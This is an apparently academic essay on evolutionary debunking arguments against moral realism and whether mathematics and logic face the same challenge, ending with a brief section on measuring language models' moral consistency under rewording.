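Realists usually prefer to say that selection and moral truth are related, most obviously because knowing what is good helped our ancestors to survive. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better. An ancestor who felt that she ought to return favours did return them, and so received more help later. She would have gained just as much if the belief had been false. Beliefs about fire are different, because someone who wrongly thinks there is no fire in front of him gets burnt. The simpler explanation also accounts for the tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of our own group, which many of us now reject. A realist who thinks that selection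 favoured true moral beliefs has to explain why it also favoured this tendency.

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that selection tracked moral truth all fail. The idea is most plausible if moral facts are a kind of natural fact, such as facts about what makes cooperation work, because ancestors who noticed them would have benefited. But Street objects that we would have to rely on our moral judgments to identify which natural facts are the moral ones, and selection influenced those judgments too.

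Street concludes that realism is false, not that our moral judgments are mistaken. She holds that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value it, so it is no coincidence that our judgments are often right. On her view, an intelligent species that had evolved like lions could reason flawlessly, reach moral conclusions that horrify us and be no more mistaken than we are.

### How an origin could undermine a belief

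In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. If you found out that someone had once slipped you this pill, you should stop relying on the belief until you had checked it, even though Napoleon did lose and your discovery is no evidence that he won. Joyce thinks we are in a similar position with morality.

1. Natural selection gave people a tendency to make moral judgments because such judgments helped their ancestors to cooperate.
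2. This explains why people make moral judgments without assuming that any of them are true.
3. Nobody has independent evidence that any of them are true.
4. If we can completely explain a belief without assuming that it is true, and we have no independent evidence for it, we should suspend judgment.
5. So we should suspend judgment about morality.

The debunking argument starts from the biological claim that selection gave us moral judgments. It makes the further claim that selection would have done so whether or not those judgments were true. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* (Levy and Levy, 2020) explains that an organism which believes it should care for its offspring seems to gain the same advantage whether or not the belief is true. The argument also needs the principle that we should then suspend judgment, which is about justification and could not be established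 by any discovery in biology. Sinclair, in *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology*, accordingly sees the debunker's challenge as bridging the gap between the evolutionary explanation and the conclusion that moral judgments are unjustified. An evolutionary origin alone isn't enough, since selection also shaped our eyes, and we have good reason to trust them.

Koon tries to bridge the gap with an example about geese. A colleague tells Alex that she has put a drug in his coffee that makes half the people who take it hallucinate geese. On his way home, Alex sees three geese in a field. He shouldn't be confident that they are there, and he can't argue that he must be immune because he can see three real geese. Her warning is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about his reliability rather than about the geese. Koon draws a general rule from this, called the independence requirement.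 When evidence casts doubt on a source of beliefs, we have to judge its reliability without relying on beliefs from that source.

He then applies the rule to morality. We have good reason to think selection favoured our moral sense because it promoted cooperation. Something that arose for one purpose is unlikely to serve another purpose chosen at random. The heart, for example, pumps blood well but can't do arithmetic. So if realism is true, our independent evidence suggests our moral sense is unreliable. We could still trust it if we had another way to check it. Writing is too recent for selection to have done much to shape our ability to read, but we can check that ability by writing a note and asking a friend what it says. Koon thinks morality allows no such check, because no observation could show whether we ought to torture children. He concludes that if realism is true, none of our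 moral beliefs are justified.

Koon illustrates the argument with aliens who feel strongly that certain regions of their planet are forbidden. They can't say why, and their philosophers argue about whether other duties ever override the duty to stay out. Human visitors work out that the regions once contained radioactive thorium, which has since decayed into lead. Selection favoured aliens who kept away, because the radiation caused mutations in their eggs and sperm. Koon thinks the aliens should give up their belief when they learn this, and he asks why our moral beliefs are any better justified.

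The aliens can defend their rule only by saying that the regions are forbidden, whereas we can give reasons against torture, starting with what it does to the victim. But this difference helps only if we have reason to trust our judgment that the victim's suffering matters, and Koon would say that this judgment comes from the same moral sense.

Koon considers the independence requirement the least secure part of his argument. Philosophers such as Thomas Kelly think we should weigh all our evidence together. If so, the fact that torture seems obviously wrong is some evidence that it is wrong. The geese example favours Koon here, because Alex's belief about the geese also seems obvious to Alex.

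### Replies that start from a moral truth

Third-factor accounts hold that moral beliefs match moral facts because some third thing led our ancestors to hold certain moral beliefs and also makes those beliefs true. Similarly, a barometer can predict a storm without either causing the other, because a drop in air pressure lowers the barometer and often brings a storm. Enoch argues that selection led us to value survival and whatever promotes it, and that survival is good, so many of our moral beliefs are true even though no moral fact ever influenced anyone. Erik Wielenberg thinks that certain mental abilities give creatures rights, and that a creature needs those same abilities to believe it has rights.

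Skarsaune's argument in *Darwin and Moral Realism* starts from pleasure and pain. People who enjoyed nourishing food and their children's welfare pursued these things harder and left more descendants, so selection spread the tendency to enjoy them, and we came to value them because we enjoy them. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, then the things we came to value this way are usually good, and selection pushed our beliefs about what is good towards the truth. Street had argued that realists could connect selection with truth only by saying that ancestors who grasped the truth did better. Skarsaune's account doesn't require ancestors to have grasped it, because selection made certain things pleasant, which both made them good and led us to value them.

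Critics reply that all these accounts assume what is in question. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova describes a patient whose optometrist warns him that his colour vision may be unreliable. The patient points to a chair and says that it is blue and looks blue to him, so he can't be colour-blind. Koon similarly argues that survival and pleasure seem good to us only because our moral sense makes them seem so, and the reliability of that sense is what is in doubt.

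Skarsaune tries to avoid this charge by not asserting that pleasure is usually good. If it is, he argues, selection helped us form true value judgments. If it isn't, many or most of our value judgments are probably false, but realists would have to accept that whatever they thought about evolution. Both claims are plausible. But someone deciding whether to trust her moral beliefs needs to know which case we are in, and that requires judging whether pleasure is usually good.

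Skarsaune's account is also limited, since he claims only that pain is usually bad for whoever feels it. That gives the stranger a reason to avoid a miserable afternoon but doesn't give Marta a reason to help him. Skarsaune allows that selection may have misled us about other things, such as whether to return good for good and ill for ill. He thinks our tendencies to do so have less power over us, since returning ill for ill is wrong in Christian ethics, for example.

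If third-factor accounts are right, we should expect only limited convergence. An intelligent species that enjoyed different things would value different things, though it might agree with us that pleasure is good. If a reasoner had not evolved, selection would not have pushed its beliefs towards the truth. If it also felt neither pleasure nor pain, Skarsaune's account would give us no reason to expect any of its beliefs about value to be correct.

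### What may a debunker assume?

Vavova argues that debunkers have to claim that the true moral beliefs are not simply the ones that help people leave descendants, or they can't show that selection misled us. The claim is plausible, because we have no duty to have as many children as possible, even though that might be an excellent way to leave descendants. But the judgment that we have no such duty is a moral one. If we may rely on moral judgments in this debate, we can start from very secure ones, such as that pain is bad, and use them to correct the rest. If we may not, then for all we know morality consists in leaving as many descendants as possible, and we have no evidence that selection misled us.

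A debunker might answer that selection was no more likely to lead us to the moral truth than drawing one of 45 names from a hat is to identify the nineteenth president of the United States. The draw has about a 2% chance of success. Vavova replies that we can calculate this chance only because we already know that the draw has nothing to do with who was president.

Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, argues that we can sometimes tell that a method is unreliable without knowing anything about its subject. Suppose each pocket of a roulette wheel holds a complete set of answers to the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and any two sets disagree on at least 40. Wherever two sets disagree, one of them is wrong, so their errors must add up to at least 40. At most one set can therefore contain fewer than 20 errors. Someone who took her beliefs from a spin of this wheel should expect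 many of them to be wrong, even if she had no idea what the questions were about.

This is a good answer to Vavova's claim that we can't have evidence of moral error without making moral assumptions, but it requires debunkers to show that evolution could easily have given us a moral outlook that conflicts widely with the one we have.

Vavova aims to show only that evolution gives us no reason to think we are mistaken, not that we are right. Her reply therefore does not imply convergence. An intelligent species with very different values could use the same reply, holding its most secure judgments fixed and correcting the others to fit them. If we met that species, our disagreement would give both sides a new reason to doubt themselves, and Vavova's dilemma would not remove that reason.

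### Could we easily have believed something else?

Justin Clarke-Doane and Dan Baras set a test for debunking arguments in *Modal Security* (2021). Some evidence undermines a belief without being evidence that the belief is false. According to the principle of modal security, such evidence can undermine a belief only by giving us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or that it is safe. A belief is sensitive if we would not have held it, using the same method, had it been false. It is safe if that method could not easily have led us to a false belief. Marta's belief that it is nearly noon is sensitive if her watch would have shown a different time had it been earlier, and safe if the watch could not easily have been wrong.

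Many realists think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise. If torture could not have been right, it is hard to make sense of asking what we would have believed if it had been. On the standard account, every conditional about an impossible situation is true, so our belief that torture is wrong automatically counts as sensitive. Bogardus (2016), in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, doubts that all such conditionals are true. You could not have been the number two, but it still seems true that if you had been, you would have been even, and false that you would have been odd.

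He also argues that knowledge doesn't require sensitivity. Jurors with overwhelming evidence of guilt can reasonably reject the theory that conspirators planted all of it, although they would have rejected that theory even if it had been true.

Safety is therefore the more promising target for a debunker. If moral truths can't vary, our moral beliefs could easily have been false only if we could easily have held different ones. So if selection would have led almost any social species to think that parents should care for their children, that belief is safe, provided it is true. A strong evolutionary explanation might then make the belief more secure.

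Koon's 2024 paper gives evidence that much of our morality was not inevitable. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6% of their genes, but male chimpanzees are violent and dominate their groups, while bonobo groups are more peaceful and dominated by coalitions of females. The primatologist Richard Wrangham traces the difference to gorillas, which competed with chimpanzees for food north of the Congo River but were absent to the south, where bonobos evolved. Koon argues that if such a small difference had such large effects, small changes in our own past could have given us very different moral beliefs. He makes an exception for a few attitudes, such as treating one's own pain as bad and a mother's affection for her children, because selection would favour these in almost any conditions.

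Bogardus replies that a belief can be safe even if something nearly made it unsafe. If teenagers tried to blow up a bridge this morning but failed because their matches were wet, you can still cross it safely this evening. Similarly, our moral beliefs might now rest on a sound method even if our ancestors nearly evolved differently. This reply is correct but limited, because debunkers and realists disagree about whether our moral method is sound, whereas anyone can inspect the bridge.

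Modal security may also be too strict. Suppose a machine stamps every card with the same long number and the words "This number is prime", and could not easily have stamped a different number. If the number is prime, a belief based on the card is safe and, on the standard account, sensitive. But someone who found out how the machine worked would surely have a reason to stop trusting the card. A defender of modal security could reply that this person now has reason to doubt that the belief is safe, because she no longer has any reason to think the number is prime. That seems to get the order of explanation backwards, since she lost that reason because nothing connects the machine with prime numbers.

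The test roughly predicts that if our moral beliefs are safe because selection would produce them in any social species, other social species should share them, but a reasoner with no evolutionary history might not. If Koon is right, even our close relatives would have started from quite different values had they become as clever as we are. But chimpanzees don't discuss ethics, so we can't infer from their behaviour what they would have believed after centuries of argument. A cleverer chimpanzee could start out believing that might makes right and later come to see something wrong with that view.

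### Can reason correct what evolution gave us?

Street considers the objection that reflection can correct for natural selection's influence on our value judgments, just as a sailor with a compass can correct for the wind and tides. She replies that we can assess a value judgment only by relying on other value judgments, so if selection distorted our value judgments, it also distorted the ones we use to check the others.

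Parfit suggested, more hopefully, that natural selection may have favoured human beings for their ability to respond to reasons, just as it favoured cheetahs for their speed and giraffes for their long necks. An ancestor who could work out from tracks where an antelope had gone ate better than one who couldn't. The same ability lets people ask whether they have any good reason to treat outsiders worse than friends. People can use an ability for things that did nothing to spread it. Astronomers, for example, understand how stars form, though such understanding didn't help anyone's ancestors leave more descendants.

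William FitzPatrick calls this use of reason autonomous moral reflection. As Bogardus describes his view, people can train the faculties that evolution gave them until their beliefs respond to moral truth. This reply supports convergence the most, because following an argument doesn't seem to require any particular ancestry. If we can reach moral truths by reasoning, a clever species that evolved like lions should be able to reach them too, and so should a reasoner that never evolved.

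Street replies that grasping independent moral truths must take a highly specialised ability, and that such abilities don't arise by accident. She compares it to the human eye, which it would be absurd to call a side effect of selection for something else. But the comparison works only if moral knowledge needs a specialised ability. Defenders of reason think it needs only the general ability to notice relevant differences and follow arguments. Koon concedes that the debunking argument might fail if our moral beliefs came from a general ability to process information and selection had never shaped them.

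Astronomy is a less helpful example than it looks, however. Many people expect heavy objects to fall much faster than light ones, but they can correct this by dropping some, and astronomers can correct their ideas with telescopes. General reasoning succeeds in these cases with the help of observations, and moral reasoning has no observations of this kind. Pure mathematics would be a closer comparison, if it is not open to the same doubts.

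Bogardus compares FitzPatrick's hope to that of a brain in a vat, which receives only false experiences and tries to discover this by thinking carefully, and he sums up the problem as "Garbage in, garbage out". This is fair if all our starting judgments are wrong in the same way, but reflection can do better if they are a mixture. Suppose 11 witnesses independently answer the same yes-or-no question. If each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, that falls to about 8%. Comparing judgments can likewise make a fairly good set much better and a fairly bad set much worse. So whether reflection corrects our evolved attitudes may depend on whether they were more often right than wrong to begin with, which debunkers and realists dispute.

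Debunkers can't reject every idea that selection influenced, because selection presumably also influenced our ideas about evidence, which their own argument relies on. Koon answers that this is a problem only for debunkers who are realists about reasons for belief. Those who think that standards of evidence depend on human attitudes and practices can use those standards without supposing that selection led us to any independent facts.

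### Does reason supply any moral premises?

If reason only makes our values consistent, capable reasoners who start from different values may still disagree. To bring them to agreement, reason would also have to supply at least one moral premise. In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer propose the principle of universal benevolence as such a premise. They take it from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that the good of one person is no more important, from the point of view of the universe, than the good of any other.

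Natural selection is unlikely to have favoured a principle of universal benevolence directly. An ancestor who shared food equally between her own children and everyone else's would probably have left fewer descendants than her neighbours. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore think that evolution doesn't explain why careful thinkers accept the principle, and that the better explanation is that reason shows it to be true. They add that we should trust a moral intuition more if careful thinkers have reached it independently.

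The independent agreement is real but incomplete. The philosopher Mozi taught impartial concern in China more than two thousand years before Sidgwick. Mencius, no less careful a thinker, condemned the doctrine because he thought it denied the special place of one's own father.

Consistency is part of the case for universal benevolence. Suppose someone believes that his own people's suffering matters and that foreigners' doesn't, and his only reason is that they are foreigners. The foreigners can say the same about him. Once he notices this, he may decide that everyone's suffering matters. But he could also decide that nobody's does, or that each people should look after its own. All three views are consistent, so logic alone gives him no reason to prefer the first.

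Sidgwick argued that if an egoist says his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, we can ask why other people's happiness isn't equally good from there. But he admitted that no argument can move an egoist who says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness and that everyone else ought to pursue theirs.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer use evolution to break the deadlock. They argue that selection easily explains why we care most about ourselves and our families, so we should distrust those attitudes. It doesn't explain universal benevolence, so they think we can keep that principle. Guy Kahane objects in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that selection explains just as easily why we think suffering is bad. If we distrust every attitude that selection explains, we have to distrust this one, and then we no longer know what a universally benevolent person should promote.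 If we keep it because it seems obvious, we can keep our special concern for our children for the same reason.

A defender could reply that pain is a special case, because anyone who feels severe pain knows directly that it is bad. This is plausible, but it means that the premise comes from experience and not from reason alone. A brilliant reasoner that had never felt anything might accept that no one's good counts for more than anyone else's, yet have to rely on us to tell it what anyone's good is. A language model isn't a clean test of this, because although it didn't evolve, it learns from the writing of people who did.

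Koon raises a similar doubt about the idea that other people's lives matter at all. He thinks that natural selection disposed us to accept this idea because it made our ancestors better at cooperating, and that anything we build on it is open to the same doubt. This would include universal benevolence, which extends concern for others to everyone, because an argument for extending that concern gives us no reason to have it in the first place.

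Rationalists, as Bogardus uses the term, make the bolder claim that we can recognize some moral truths just by thinking about them, without relying on evolved feelings. If they are right, debunking arguments don't undermine these insights, though Bogardus thinks rationalism is hard to reconcile with the view that nature is all there is. Rationalism also gives the clearest prediction of convergence, since any sufficiently capable reasoner should be able to have the same insights, whatever its history. But it gives us no guidance when people report conflicting insights, as Mozi and Mencius might have.

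Even if every capable reasoner accepted universal benevolence, Ivo and Lena could still disagree. The principle rules out favouring Marta's friend merely because he is her friend, so accepting it might remove one evolved bias from their dispute. But Ivo's reason was that Marta had made a promise.

Bogardus thinks that the existing debunking arguments all fail, but he proposes a new one that he considers a serious threat to many realists. Suppose your thermometer reads 70 degrees, and you learn that it could easily have read 80 in the same room. You should lose confidence in it, because you have no independent reason to prefer 70 to 80. According to Bogardus, we are in a similar position if our species could easily have evolved differently and used the same methods to reach moral beliefs that conflict with ours.

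Those methods include reflection, so the argument assumes that our differently evolved counterparts would still disagree with us after thinking as hard as we have. If good reasoning would lead them to our view, or lead both of us to a third, the comparison with the thermometer fails. Debunkers therefore can't use this argument as evidence against convergence. Realists also can't answer it by simply assuming that the counterparts would come to agree with us.

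## Are mathematics and logic open to the same challenge?

Most philosophers who doubt morality on evolutionary grounds do not want to doubt arithmetic. If the debunking argument worked equally well against the belief that 1 + 1 = 2, many people would conclude that the argument was flawed. Joyce, who compared moral beliefs to the effects of a pill, accepts that this would be a fatal objection, but he thinks the argument does not work against arithmetic.

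The usual reason for treating arithmetic differently from ethics is that arithmetical beliefs helped our ancestors only because they were true. Suppose one lion goes behind a bush from the left and another from the right, and later one comes out. An ancestor who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 keeps away because a lion is still there, while one who believes that 1 + 1 = 1 goes to pick berries and gets eaten. Returning favours, by contrast, would have helped an ancestor whether or not she really ought to have returned them. Joyce sees no way to explain why believing that 1 + 1 = 2 was useful without assuming that it is true.

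### Lions and numbers

Clarke-Doane replies in *Debunking Arguments* that this confuses arithmetic with logic. "1 + 1 = 2" is a claim about numbers, namely that adding 1 to itself gives 2. The ancestor's safety depended on a logical truth about lions: if exactly one lion went in from the left, exactly one went in from the right, and none did both, then exactly two went in.

That sentence contains number words, but it doesn't refer to numbers. "Exactly one lion went in from the left" means that some lion did, and any lion that did is that same lion. "Exactly two lions went in" means that a lion went in, a different lion also went in, and any lion that went in is one of these. With the number words spelled out, the sentence is a truth of first-order logic, the standard logic of "some", "all", "not", "and", "or" and "is the same thing as", so someone who thinks there are no numbers can accept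 it.

We can therefore explain why the arithmetical belief was useful without assuming that it is true.

1. Ancestors who believed that 1 + 1 = 2 expected two lions when one had gone in from each side.
2. As a matter of logic, there were two lions.
3. So these ancestors kept away from the bush when only one lion had come out, and survived.

If we should distrust moral beliefs because we can explain them without assuming that they are true, we should distrust arithmetic for the same reason. *Morality and Mathematics* (Clarke-Doane, 2012) argues that anyone who rejects moral realism on evolutionary grounds is under pressure to reject mathematical realism too.

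Someone could avoid this by treating "1 + 1 = 2" as shorthand for many logical truths about lions, berries and so on. But then arithmetic would no longer describe numbers, and the argument is directed at people who think it does. On their view, numbers have no location and affect nothing, so the lions would have behaved the same way whatever the numbers were like.

Matthew Braddock, Andreas Mogensen and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objected in 2012 that Clarke-Doane's explanation is too narrow. Believing that 1 + 1 = 2 also helped people keep track of cliffs and children, and a logical truth about lions doesn't explain that. One way to make the explanation general is to use second-order logic, in which a single claim can cover all properties, including being a lion and being a cliff. Clarke-Doane admits that many philosophers find our knowledge of second-order logic about as mysterious as our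 knowledge of arithmetic. He also suggests using a template, in which "lion" is replaced by a blank that we can fill with any word for a kind of thing. I think the template is the better answer, because natural selection worked only through particular encounters, and each of them has its own logical truth.

### Being justified and being reliable

Suppose Clarke-Doane is wrong about the lions, and the evolutionary explanation does assume that 1 + 1 = 2. He thinks this still wouldn't explain why our mathematical beliefs are reliable, meaning that they tend to be true. It would at most explain why we are justified in holding them.

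An example from the philosopher Hartry Field helps separate having good reason to trust someone's beliefs from being able to explain why they are accurate. A man who has never left home claims to have mostly true beliefs about each day's events in a remote village in Nepal. If the village newspaper confirmed everything he told us, we would be justified in believing his claim. But we would still want to know how he managed to be right, and we would be very suspicious if no explanation seemed possible.

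Similarly, suppose our best theory of human evolution implied that 1 + 1 = 2. Evidence for the theory would then be evidence that 1 + 1 = 2, so we would be justified in believing it. We would still not have explained how people's beliefs about numbers came to match the facts.

Every logical truth follows from any statement, so it follows from any explanation of why someone believes it. This is not enough to rule out that the belief is true by luck, because it holds even for someone who acquired the belief from a blow to the head.

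Clarke-Doane claims that arithmetic and ethics are in the same position with respect to evolutionary explanations, so people who are confident about mathematics can't use evolution alone to dismiss ethics. He does not conclude that we should doubt arithmetic. If his principle of modal security is right, an evolutionary explanation need not undermine either subject.

### How did we come to reason well?

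The lion explanation replaces a truth of arithmetic with a truth of logic, so we can ask the same question about logic. The logical claims that people accept after reflection are mostly true. Schechter (2010) argues in *The Reliability Challenge and the Epistemology of Logic* that this is striking and needs an explanation.

He starts by comparing reasoning with sight. We can explain how our eyes give us true beliefs and how we came to have such eyes. It is also easy to say how reasoning works. We follow rules, such as inferring P from "P and Q", that never lead from truth to falsehood. It is much harder to say how we came to have such good rules when there are so many bad ones.

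Explaining why we have the particular rules we do would not be enough to explain why they are reliable. Suppose a fair coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row, and a physicist explains each toss by the movement of the hand and the air. We would still not know why every toss was heads. In the same way, a separate history of each rule might not explain why all of them are reliable.

In *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, Schechter sketches an answer based on natural selection. If an ancestor knows that a predator is in one of two groves, and learns that it isn't in the second, she had better conclude that it is in the first. Strictly speaking, her conclusion adds no information to what she already believed. But she won't avoid the first grove until she draws it, so deduction puts information into a form she can act on.

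This explains why selection might favour rules that work for predators and food, but our rules also work for distant galaxies and for sentences far longer than any our ancestors needed. Schechter thinks this is a side effect, because the simplest rules that work where survival is at stake also work everywhere else. A rule that worked for predators but failed for galaxies would need an extra condition, which would make it harder to store and use.

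Selection doesn't always favour accuracy. A nervous animal that often mistakes a shadow for a leopard may live longer than one that makes fewer mistakes. But people use deduction for every subject, so a general tendency to err in one direction would be much less useful. Schechter also suggests that slow, accurate reasoning helped our ancestors make long-term plans, when mistakes were serious and they had time to think.

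Schechter's account is speculative. He claims only that an evolutionary explanation is possible, and he assumes that classical logic is roughly correct. Still, his account has an advantage over the corresponding account of morality. A rule that leads from truths to falsehoods will eventually cause someone to make a practical mistake, such as going to the wrong place, but a mistaken moral belief need not carry that risk.

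### Using logic to defend logic

Schechter relies on deduction to explain why deduction is reliable, much as scientists use their eyes to study how eyes work. He has no alternative, since nobody can defend an explanation without drawing conclusions. His account would therefore not persuade someone who, like Carroll's tortoise, refused to draw any. Schechter aims to remove a tension between three things that most of us believe: our reasoning is reliable, logic does not depend on us, and we are products of evolution.

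But such a circular explanation is weak evidence that the rules are good. The logician Arthur Prior invented a word, "tonk", with two rules: from "P" you may infer "P tonk Q", and from "P tonk Q" you may infer "Q". Someone who followed both rules could infer anything from anything, including that her own rules were reliable. An intuitionist could also give most of Schechter's explanation in defence of intuitionistic logic.

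Jack Woods thinks nobody can even raise the challenge against elementary logic. To argue that our logical beliefs are right more often than chance would predict, we need some probability theory. To argue that one explanation is better than another, we need to work out what each implies. So if the challenge persuaded us to give up elementary logic, we would also have to give up the reasoning that had persuaded us.

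Schechter (2018), in *Is There a Reliability Challenge for Logic?*, replies that good arguments can overturn their own starting points. For example, a proof that √2 is irrational can begin by supposing that it is rational. Schechter adds that the challenge doesn't require us to give up logic, since we could instead decide that logic depends on us, or change some other part of our view of the world.

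This is like Street's response to the challenge about value, which was to keep her value judgments and reject realism. Clarke-Doane objects that people don't usually respond to debunking this way. If a man tells us about a new species of bird and we find out that he is a pathological liar, we stop believing what he said rather than decide that facts about birds depend on us. This seems right about birds, but we can easily do without beliefs about a new species, and we can't do without logic.

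Field objects to the evolutionary answer itself. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and selection favoured it for pumping blood. We can check this by imagining a heart that does only one of these things. A silent heart that pumped blood would have spread, and a noisy heart that pumped none would not. The claim that selection favoured people for reasoning correctly needs a similar test, in which we imagine that a different logic was correct and ask which people would then have survived. But we would have to work out the answer using that other logic, and if it was very unlike ours, we would have no idea how to do that.

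Schechter answers that this test would rule out good explanations. Any creature with a heart that pumps blood also has a heart that pumps blood while classical logic is correct. We can't imagine one without the other, yet we know why hearts spread. We can also see that our reliability needs explaining without imagining a different logic, because we can easily imagine people who reason by worse rules.

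He then says more carefully that selection may have favoured a logic that is roughly correct, powerful enough to be useful and simple enough to use. Both classical and intuitionistic logic probably meet this description. If so, we should expect evolved reasoners to agree about predators and groves but not necessarily about the law of excluded middle, and the history of the dispute roughly fits this.

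A moral realist may complain of a double standard. Critics reject third-factor accounts as circular because they rely on a moral premise, such as that survival is good, yet Schechter is allowed to rely on logic in defending logic. Koon's independence requirement, applied strictly, would rule out both. The best reason for making an exception for logic is that everyone needs it to discuss any challenge, including the one to morality. By contrast, people can describe how moral feelings evolved without making a moral judgment, even if, as Vavova argues, they need one to show that evolution misled us.

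Schechter doubts that selection can explain as much about mathematics as about logic. Selection may have favoured consistent theories, but a consistent theory can be false if mathematics describes one particular set of objects. He thinks morality is the hardest case, because reasoning correctly about it has so little obvious connection with survival.

### The numbers without 17

The problem about mathematics would be much easier to solve if every coherent theory were true of something. Berry (2017) argues in *(Probably) not companions in guilt* that this is close to how mathematicians already work, and that ethics differs from mathematics in this respect.

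She points out that mathematicians could study a structure just like the natural numbers except that it leaves out 17. Sums that normally come to 17, such as 8 + 9, would need another value, which might be 13. The result would be ugly and probably useless, but theorems about it would be just as true as theorems about the ordinary numbers. The mathematicians would be studying a different structure, not making a mistake about our numbers.

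On this view, mathematicians only have to describe a structure coherently and work out correctly what follows from the description to be right. They don't also have to be lucky enough to choose the right structure.

Berry holds that once mathematicians have chosen to study the ordinary numbers, they can't make up the answers, because every question about those numbers has a definite answer, even if nobody can prove it from the usual axioms. By "coherent" she means more than free of derivable contradictions, so she can't assume a computer could always check for coherence. Schechter thinks that accepting every consistent theory means giving up the objectivity of mathematics, and that arithmetic is not just one theory among many. Berry would reply that the answers about each structure are objective even though mathematicians are free to choose which structure to study.

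She also has to explain how people can tell which descriptions are coherent, and she thinks they learned this from ordinary objects. Whatever actually happens is possible, so if someone doubts that three relationships could fit together in a certain way, we can convince him by pointing out that friendship, being a nephew and having served together in the army fit together that way in the Swedish royal family.

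People can also learn what is impossible. With three toppings, there are eight different ways to order an ice cream, counting a plain one, so nine people never order nine different combinations. The same limit applies to three tossed coins and to any three properties of planets or poems. It is much simpler to conclude that a ninth combination is impossible than to suppose that a separate law of nature prevents it in each case.

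People can form general principles from such cases and extend them to infinite collections, which nobody has observed. Berry compares this to predicting what the birds on an unexplored island are like after studying birds in New Mexico. We would expect the island's birds to have hollow bones, but we would be less sure about most of their other traits. Mathematicians likewise have fewer and less confident beliefs about very large infinities, and the continuum hypothesis remains unsettled.

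Moral realists can't use the same strategy for a community with different views about what is permissible, such as the people on Horgan and Timmons's imaginary planet. Realists think that this community, unlike the mathematicians who left out 17, would disagree with us, and that at least one side would be wrong. So realists have to explain how, out of all the coherent views about what is permissible, we came to hold the right one, or something near it.

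Kantians hope to show that only one moral view is fully coherent. Berry thinks this is much less promising than the corresponding project in mathematics. She writes that an AI system that wanted only to make as many paper clips as possible seems perfectly coherent but wrong about morality. Other realists credit us with a general ability to recognise reasons. Natural selection might well have made us good at recognising reasons to believe that a lion is near, or to do what achieves our goals. It is much less clear why that would also make us good at recognising how we ought to treat strangers.

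Berry's conclusion is modest, as the "Probably" in her title suggests. She claims only that someone can now reasonably accept realism about mathematics and reject it about morals. That is enough to answer the charge of inconsistency, but it does not show that moral realism is false. She allows that Kantians may succeed, that the view of mathematics she relies on may be wrong, and that moral knowledge may have some quite different explanation.

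### Rival geometries and a single choice

In Euclid's geometry, given a line and a point beside it, you can draw exactly one line through the point that never meets the first, while in hyperbolic geometry you can draw many. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in Euclid's geometry and to less in hyperbolic geometry. As pure mathematics, the two don't conflict, and the same person can prove theorems in both. Which of them describes physical space is a separate question.

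Clarke-Doane takes a similar view of disputes about the axioms of set theory. In *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024), a summary of his book on the subject, he still holds that mathematical beliefs are no more self-evident, provable or supported by observation than moral ones. But he now argues that the two subjects differ in another way, because practical questions need a single answer.

If we treated ethics like geometry, Ivo and Lena would each be right about their own kind of wrongness. This would explain the reliability of their moral beliefs as easily as Berry explains the reliability of mathematicians. But Marta would still have to decide whether to stop. In a passage that Berry quotes, Clarke-Doane writes, "In the practical realm, we have to take a stand." He explains in his comments on Williamson that deciding what to do ends in an intention, and nobody can both do something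 and not do it.

Clarke-Doane concludes that practical questions are objective in a way that mathematical questions are not, but that no facts answer them. This is surprising because many philosophers use "objective" and "real" almost interchangeably. He also counts questions about what to believe as practical. So two logics might each be correct about its own kind of validity, and someone who had to draw a conclusion would still need to decide which to rely on.

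Berry raises two objections in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*. She suggests that people who understand the word "ought" can't sincerely conclude that they ought to do something and still treat whether to do it as an open question, unless they are weak-willed or conflicted. If Marta learned about a foreign standard and began to hesitate, she would be reconsidering what she ought to do, not choosing between "ought" and a foreign counterpart. Berry also doubts that taking a stand commits Marta to thinking that her choice fits the facts better than the alternatives. If it doesn't, Marta has no lucky match between her choice and the facts to explain.

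Both objections are reasonable, but neither removes the practical disagreement. If Berry is right about "ought", Ivo and Lena can't simply regard their verdicts as equally good answers, because each verdict comes with an intention or a recommendation. And if Marta can choose without thinking that the facts favour her choice, Ivo can choose differently, also without thinking that the facts favour his choice.

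This affects how much we can learn about ethics from agreement among mathematicians. When two mathematicians choose different axioms, each can accept the other's theorems as correct for those axioms, so we don't count them as disagreeing, and their choices never have to converge. If Ivo and Lena agree only about what follows from each principle, Marta still has no answer.

Ethics could therefore be as well founded as mathematics and still show much less convergence. So persistent moral disagreement is not good evidence that moral beliefs are less justified than mathematical ones. Even if moral realists establish that the two have the same standing, they haven't given us a reason to expect more capable reasoners to agree about what to do.

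People sometimes have to choose between geometries too. A surveyor mapping a continent needs a geometry that fits the ground, but she can test the fit by adding up the measured angles of a large triangle. Ivo and Lena have nothing comparable to measure. If Berry is right, a mathematician can reach the truth just by avoiding contradictions and working out what her axioms imply, but that is not enough to settle what Marta should do.

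## Do language models reason more consistently about morality as they scale?

Suppose two people describe the same situation to a language model. One gets the answer that Marta should keep her promise, and the other that she should break it to help a stranger. These answers can't both be right, and researchers can count such conflicts without knowing which answer is wrong. Several groups have studied whether larger models are more consistent, and their results depend heavily on what they measured.

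### What there is to measure

The simplest measure is stability under rewording, meaning that a model gives the same verdict when the same situation is described in other words. The same test works in mathematics. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses grade-school problems because each has a single correct number. If a model does worse after a faithful rewording, a dispute about the right answer can't be the reason. Moral dilemmas usually have no agreed answer, so researchers can only count how often the verdict changes.

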